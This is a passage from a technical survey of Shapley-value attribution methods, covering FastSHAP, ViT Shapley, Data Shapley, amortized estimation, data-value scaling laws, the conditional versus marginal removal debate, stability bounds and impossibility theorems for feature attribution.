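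Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. On three of them, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer, or 250 to 1,000 with paired sampling. The best competitor, which samples feature orderings in opposite pairs, needed 200 to 500. These figures exclude the computation used for training.

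The image experiments include training time. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and scored 196 regions of each image. FastSHAP explained 1,000 Imagenette images in about two seconds, while KernelSHAP with the same surrogate took almost ten hours. But training took nearly two and a half hours on Imagenette and eleven and a half on CIFAR-10. KernelSHAP could have explained about 250 Imagenette images or 1,500 CIFAR-10 images in those times, so FastSHAP makes little sense for someone with only a few images to explain.

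The researchers could not compute true Shapley values for the images, so they hid or revealed the highest-scoring regions and measured how often the predicted class stayed the same. When they hid these regions from CIFAR-10 images, average agreement fell to 0.42 with FastSHAP's ranking and 0.52 with the ranking from GradCAM, a gradient-based method that was next best. On Imagenette the two were almost level, at 0.51 and 0.52. When the researchers revealed the regions instead, KernelSHAP with the surrogate did better than FastSHAP on both datasets, with 0.86 against 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 against 0.79 on Imagenette. The image version of FastSHAP omitted the correction in step 4, so its scores need not sum to the change in the prediction.

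### ViT Shapley: hiding patches from a transformer

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), Covert, Kim and Lee adapted FastSHAP to the architecture then taking over computer vision. They presented the work as a talk at ICLR in 2023. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches (196 in this paper) and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from the others, in proportions that depend on their attention weights. These weights describe only one step in a long computation, though researchers often read them as importance scores.

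Attention also makes it easy to hide a patch. In each layer, the method sets the patch's attention scores to a large negative number before the model converts them into weights. The weights become practically zero, so no other token receives anything from the patch.

The classifier still has to make predictions when patches are missing. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most ways of hiding them worked about equally well. When more were missing, predictions drifted unless Covert and colleagues had first fine-tuned the classifier on images with random patches hidden. After fine-tuning, attention masking did no better than setting the pixels to zero, so the fine-tuning mattered more than the masking technique. They used the fine-tuned classifier as the surrogate.

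The explainer was another fine-tuned vision transformer, trained with FastSHAP's loss. Covert and colleagues proved a limit on its average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. Reducing the explainer's loss lowers the limit on the error. A user can't work out the size of the error from the formula, because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown.

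Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with ten other methods on Imagenette, the MURA collection of bone and joint X-rays, and photographs of 37 pet breeds. In the insertion test, they revealed patches from most to least important and averaged the probability of the true class along the way, so a higher score is better. In the deletion test, they removed patches in the same order, so a lower score is better.

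| Method | Imagenette insertion | Imagenette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP (modified gradients) | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

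The insertion scores are close together, but ViT Shapley does clearly better on deletion, especially for the X-rays. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, does worse than a random order on insertion. ViT Shapley also gives different explanations for different classes, while many of the other methods highlight much the same patches for every class. Its estimates were about as accurate as those KernelSHAP produced with 120,000 model evaluations.

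These tests favour ViT Shapley somewhat, because they use the same fine-tuned classifier that it learned to explain. It still did best when a separately trained model made the predictions. But when the researchers retrained a classifier on images without the important patches, several other methods did better on deletion. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the deleted area, which can reveal the missing object. When they withheld the patches' positions from the retrained model, deleting the patches that ViT Shapley rated most important again reduced accuracy fastest for small numbers of deleted patches.

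### An objection to masks and surrogates

In *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Fan, Yang and Ma object to both ways of handling hidden patches. A model that has seen only whole images may respond unreliably to masked ones, and any error carries over to the scores. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley avoid this by using a surrogate model, but the explainer then describes the surrogate rather than the model the user asked about.

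They train one network to both predict and explain. It gives every patch a score for each class, and its prediction is the sum of those scores, so they add up correctly by construction. During training, the network also processes a copy of the image with some patches missing. A second loss pushes its prediction for that copy towards the sum of the scores that the remaining patches received in the full image. This is the same loss as FastSHAP's, with the model as its own surrogate.

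The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.8%, compared with 75.0% for a standard vision transformer of the same size. When Fan and colleagues perturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.80 with their scores and 0.68 with ViT Shapley's. But the two methods explained different models, and a network whose prediction is a sum of patch scores may be easier to explain.

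The objection to surrogates is sound, since a surrogate matches the original model's average output only as well as its training allows. But the remedy changes the model, so it can't be used to explain a model that someone else has already trained and deployed. ViT Shapley also doesn't need a surrogate when the classifier was trained with random masking, and Covert and colleagues found similar results in that case.

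### From features to training examples

Shapley values can also score training data. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, later one of Covert's postdoctoral advisers, introduced Data Shapley. The players are the training examples, and the value of a set of examples is the performance, such as the accuracy, of a model trained on it. An example's score is its average contribution to that performance. Low scores can help identify mislabelled examples, and high scores can help people decide what kind of data to collect. Data Shapley takes even more computation than feature attribution, because each evaluation means training a new model and a dataset may have many thousands of examples.

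Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found a simple way to reduce the cost of both tasks. They run a cheap estimator briefly on each example, which gives a very noisy score, and train a network to predict these noisy scores. Let $a$ be the true score for an input, $\tilde a$ an estimate that is right on average, and $g$ the network's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g - \tilde a)^2\big] = (g - a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde a).$$

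The noise adds a constant to the expected loss whatever the network predicts, so the best prediction is still $a$. In the loan example, one random order of the features gives income a score of 0.30 or 0.50 with equal probability. A network that predicts $g$ has an expected loss of $(g - 0.40)^2 + 0.01$, which is smallest when $g$ is the true value, 0.40. In practice, each input has only one noisy score, and the network averages out the noise by learning from similar inputs.

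Bias does not average out in this way. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, which is known to be biased and gave poor results. KernelSHAP's small bias did no visible harm. A network trained on noisy KernelSHAP scores for Imagenette was as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training scores had used about a tenth as many. For the same total computation, the network was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP, so the method's advantage over FastSHAP is that it works with any unbiased estimator.

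The largest test on training data used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, while earlier studies had typically valued fewer than 1,000 examples. With only five samples per image, the raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with accurate scores, and the network raised this to 0.81. The network also scored unseen images almost as well. On two tabular datasets, the gain was small with 250 examples and grew with the size of the dataset. The method can still fail when the scores are very noisy, and a user can't easily tell beforehand how much computation a given accuracy will take.

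### How an example's value shrinks

Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over training sets of every size, which hides how the contribution changes as a dataset grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured that change. They found that the average improvement from adding an example $z$ to a random dataset of size $k$ follows

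$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}},$$

where $c(z)$ sets the size of the contribution and $\alpha(z)$ how fast it shrinks. The formula explained 93% to 99% of the variation in average contributions across three datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. Most exponents lay around 1 to 1.5.

Because the exponents differ, the ranking of examples can change with dataset size. In a dataset of 100, an example with $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ contributes twice as much as one with $c = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$. At 400 they contribute equally, and at 1,000 the second contributes about 60% more.

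For logistic regression, the exponent depends strongly on an example's distance from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. Contributions from distant examples shrink faster. Covert and colleagues suggest this is because almost any example helps a model with little data find the boundary, but once the model has more data, only nearby examples help refine it. Distance is only part of the explanation, since exponents still varied widely among examples close to the boundary and agreed only weakly between types of model.

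To see whether this matters for choosing data, the researchers picked 20 examples from a pool of 1,000 and added them to a dataset of 100 or 1,000. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose by these percentage points:

| How the 20 examples were chosen | Added to 100 | Added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value at size 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 |
| Predicted value at size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| Shapley value | 2.06 | 0.18 |
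| At random | 2.01 | 0.04 |

The best examples for the small dataset were almost useless for the large one. Shapley values worked well for datasets of 1,000 examples but no better than chance for datasets of 100, so someone with little data should not rely on them. The pattern was the same for film reviews, but for particle physics data the choice of method made little difference at size 100.

The formula predicts how much an example would contribute to a random dataset, not to the one the user already has. Twenty near-copies of a valuable example would all rank highly, even though the last would add almost nothing. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their experiments also used only simple models and small datasets.

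Covert has also used masking to train vision models. In *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model so that its representations of some image patches were enough to reproduce the output of a frozen copy given only those patches. Systems that answer questions about images did better at tasks such as locating and counting objects when they used the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning took less than 1% of the computation used for the original pretraining.

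## What attribution scores can and cannot reveal about a model (2020 to 2026)

Suppose a model has two features that are exact copies of each other. Each is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2, so its average output is 0. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

Under conditional removal, each feature can be inferred from the other, so the output is 1 once either is known, and each feature's Shapley value is 0.5. Under marginal removal, feature 1 is not inferred from feature 2, so the output stays at its average of 0 when only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

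Both results are correct. The conditional scores measure the information that each feature carries about the output, while the marginal scores measure how the function uses each feature. To compute the marginal scores, however, an analyst has to run the model on inputs that never occur, such as 1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2. This causes no problem here, but a model that outputs $10x_1 - 9x_2$ would have marginal scores of 10 and −9, even though it agrees with the original on every real input. Its conditional scores would still be 0.5 each.

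### The dispute over conditional and marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP's official definition, which uses conditional removal, was wrong and that marginal removal, which SHAP used as a shortcut, was right. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output. In causal analysis, seeing that a variable has some value differs from setting it to that value. Seeing that an applicant has a high income changes what one expects their debt to be, but typing a high income into the bank's program doesn't change the debt field. Marginal removal corresponds to typing in the value. The argument doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other in the world, because it concerns only the numbers that enter the program.

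They also explained why the Shapley conditions don't settle the matter. The dummy condition requires a zero score only for a feature that never changes the game's value. Under conditional removal, the ignored copy raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so it can get a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it. Janzing and colleagues warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, which Covert's surrogate models later provided.

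Merrick and Taly made a similar objection in *The Explanation Game* (2019), using a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The model recommends every man and no woman. A man who lifts well scores 1 and the average is 0.90, so the difference to explain is 0.10. Conditional removal gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, since every good lifter in the data is male. This makes a purely sexist rule look as if it were based partly on lifting ability. Marginal removal gives the full 0.10 to his sex.

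Marginal removal can also produce odd scores. If the model recommends only men who lift well, it treats sex and lifting alike, but the same man gets 0.05 for his sex and 0.45 for his lifting because most applicants are men and only half lift well. Merrick and Taly concluded that a score compares an input with a reference group, and that users should choose the group to suit their question.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value has mathematical properties that may not fit what people expect from an explanation. They advised against using it to measure feature importance except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. For example, correlated features share credit. If the dataset in the opening example gained a third copy of the feature, conditional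 removal would give each copy a third of the credit, so feature 1 would lose importance even though the model had not changed.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one. For example, if one of two features raises the prediction by 0.20 on its own and lowers it by 0.20 when the model already has the other, its average contribution is zero. The paper proves that such functions exist but does not establish how often trained models behave this way.

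Covert and colleagues respond to the early criticisms in "Explaining by Removing". They accept that conditional removal can make a feature look important when the model does not use it, and that this may confuse users. But they consider it useful for detecting bias and for learning about relationships in the data. They suggest causal approaches, such as marginal removal, for users who want to know how the model calculates its output.

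The moving company example shows why bias detection might need conditional scores. Suppose the model recommends everyone who lifts well, regardless of sex. A woman who does not lift well scores 0 against an average of 0.50. Marginal removal gives −0.50 to her lifting and nothing to her sex. Conditional removal gives −0.25 to each, because no woman in the data lifts well. The score for sex would be misleading as a description of the rule, but it shows that the rule excludes every woman in the data. An auditor needs both sets of scores to learn both what the rule uses and whom it excludes.

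A third option uses the real causal relations between features. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) proposed setting the known features by hand and letting the missing ones respond as they would in the world. In the opening example, if feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 2 has no effect on feature 1, and the scores are 1 and 0, but if feature 2 causes feature 1, the scores are 0.5 each. The method therefore needs causal knowledge that an analyst often lacks.

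### Why tests of explanations can be circular

Experiments may not settle the dispute, because the deletion and insertion tests from the ViT Shapley experiments also have to hide pixels. Covert and colleagues showed how much the way pixels are hidden matters.

One experiment used Shapley values to explain a classifier's loss on 100 MNIST digits, with several rules for removing pixels, such as replacing them with zeros or using a surrogate model. The tests tracked the loss instead of the probability of the true class, so here a higher deletion score and a lower insertion score are better.

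| How the test hides pixels | Deletion, zeros explanation | Deletion, surrogate explanation | Insertion, zeros explanation | Insertion, surrogate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Surrogate model | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Separate model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

Each explanation clearly performs best when the test hides pixels the same way it does. The background of an MNIST digit is already zero, so replacing a background pixel with zero changes nothing, and the zeros explanation always gives it a score of zero. But an empty area can be informative. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, and the surrogate explanation can rank it highly. A test that hides pixels with zeros gives no credit for finding the gap, because replacing it with zeros leaves the image unchanged.

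Testing with the separate model in the last row favours the surrogate, even though that model did not help to produce either explanation, because a model trained with missing pixels also approximates conditional removal. Covert and colleagues note that this test measures the information in the pixels rather than faithfulness to the original classifier, and they advise users to choose a test that matches their purpose. A deletion score therefore can't show which removal rule is right, but it can compare two methods that use the same rule.

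### How far the scores can move

An explanation would be of little use if a tiny change to the input or the model could transform it. For an input $x$ and a nearby input $x'$, Lin and colleagues proved that

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\| \le g \cdot h \cdot \|x-x'\|,$$

where $g$ depends on the removal rule and $h$ on the summary. With default values or marginal removal, $g$ equals $L$, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. With conditional removal it is $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest size of the model's output, and $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change as the known ones change. A small rise in income then affects the explanation twice, through the model and through the debts that the analyst considers likely.

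The paper gives a formula for $M$ when features are normally distributed. With two standardized features and $L = B = 1$, the factor $g$ is 1 when the features are independent, about 2.2 when their correlation is 0.5, and about 11 when it is 0.99. Conditional removal therefore has the weakest guarantee when features are strongly dependent, which is also when it differs most from marginal removal.

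The position reverses when the model changes. For two models $f$ and $f'$,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\| \le h \cdot \|f-f'\|.$$

The distance between the models is the largest difference between their outputs, measured over realistic inputs for conditional removal and over all inputs for marginal removal or default values. The models $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ from the opening example have the same output on every realistic input, so their conditional scores must be identical. On the impossible input $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, their outputs are 1 and 19. Because of this difference of 18, their marginal scores can differ by up to 51, and they actually differ by 12.7.

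Researchers have built models whose reliance on a sensitive feature doesn't show up in LIME or SHAP, which an owner could use to mislead an auditor. These models discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that the explanation method creates. Christopher Frye and colleagues found that conditional removal can expose the hidden feature, and Lin and colleagues cite this finding and explain it with a theorem. The theorem assumes an exact conditional distribution, so the protection depends on estimating that distribution accurately.

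The factor $h$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and scores from removing one feature at a time, so it doesn't distinguish them. Another bound does, because it multiplies the overall change in the predictions for all $2^d$ subsets by a factor that depends on the summary. With 12 features, this factor is 0.03 for Banzhaf values, 0.41 for Shapley values and 3.6 for removing one feature at a time. Averaging over many subsets cancels out much of the change. The Shapley value has the smallest factor among a broad class of summaries whose scores sum to the total.

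Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative because the bounds cover the worst case over all inputs. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would be perfectly stable. The researchers therefore checked that scores change when they should by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. On wine quality data, removal-based scores lost their resemblance to the originals faster than scores from two gradient-based methods did.

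### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that a feature's positive score can fail completely as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the prediction. People often read scores this way, for example by taking a positive score for income to mean that more income should raise the prediction.

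Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness (another name for the efficiency condition) and linearity. Linearity, in their sense, means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP with marginal removal meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input.

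The opening example shows that conditional removal can violate the linearity condition. The model does not use feature 2, so feature 2 should get zero, but conditional removal gives it 0.5. The theorem therefore does not cover conditional Shapley values when features depend on each other. These values can still mislead someone who uses them to predict the effect of a change, as the 0.5 would here.

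A model with one feature illustrates the theorem. Suppose a bank's model uses only income to predict whether applicants will repay, and it gives one applicant a 0.80 chance when the average is 0.50. By completeness, income must get a score of 0.30. Two models can share this prediction and average even if one's predictions rise with income near the applicant's current income and the other's fall. Both give income the same score, so she cannot tell from the score whether a raise would help her.

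The general proof also constructs models with the same scores and different local behaviour. It needs two assumptions:

- The reference data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

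Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". They measure the rate of correct answers under each hypothesis, taking the worst case over all models that fit it, and prove that the two rates can't sum to more than 1. A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each, as does always giving the same answer, with 1 and 0. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that the scores come with no guarantee for this task, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are random or wrong for most models.

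Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the researchers also looked at typical ones. In one family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the score did not match the sign of the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution scores could show if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

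The results do not affect several uses of attribution. For a linear model, the scores show the effect of changing a feature, and the gradient shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem does not cover global scores such as SAGE values. Local Shapley values still divide the gap between a prediction and the average, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a forecast of what would happen if a feature changed.

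Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A loan officer who wants to know whether a higher income would help can enter a higher income and look at the output. This is harder with several features at once. The researchers calculate that testing whether changes of 5% in a group of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1% would take about 20,000 evaluations to detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

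*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and it also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. Grouping would also resolve the disagreement in the opening example, because the pair of copies gets a score of 1 under both removal rules. However, the score would no longer show which copy the model uses.

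### Reporting the assumptions

By 2026 the debate had moved from which method is correct towards what researchers should disclose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) classifies methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between the reference and the input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Unlike Covert's framework, this taxonomy includes gradient-based methods, but it covers only local scores and so excludes SAGE.

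Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions. To illustrate the problem, they cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attribution scores. Their survey covers 105 works, nearly all from before 2025.

However, they inaccurately describe the impossibility theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do satisfy the theorem's two conditions, but satisfying them guarantees little about the model's local behaviour.

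If researchers disclosed their assumptions, a reader could discount a result when both the explanation and its test had replaced pixels with zeros. But researchers can disclose every assumption and still have chosen the wrong ones for the question.

### Text and internal computation

The same choices arise with language models. To find out which passages in a prompt influenced an answer, an analyst can delete passages and measure the change in the answer's probability. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the probability is 0.90 with either or both of them and 0.10 with neither. Removing one passage at a time gives each a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.40. A language model accepts prompts of different lengths, so the analyst doesn't have to put anything in place of a deleted passage. But deleting a passage, blanking it out and replacing it with other plausible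 text are different removal rules and may give different scores.

Scores for inputs also don't show how the model gets from the input to the output. Lin and colleagues note that any two models with the same output for every input get the same scores from every removal-based method. Even perfectly accurate scores therefore could not distinguish a program that adds two digits by arithmetic from one that looks up the sum in a table. Lin and colleagues consider this a natural property, and it is sensible if the question is which inputs matter.

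Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish interpretability, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, from attribution, the narrower task of dividing one prediction among its features. They leave mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, largely outside their survey. An analyst could apply Shapley values to a network's internal components instead of its inputs, but would need a rule for what the network does when a component is missing.
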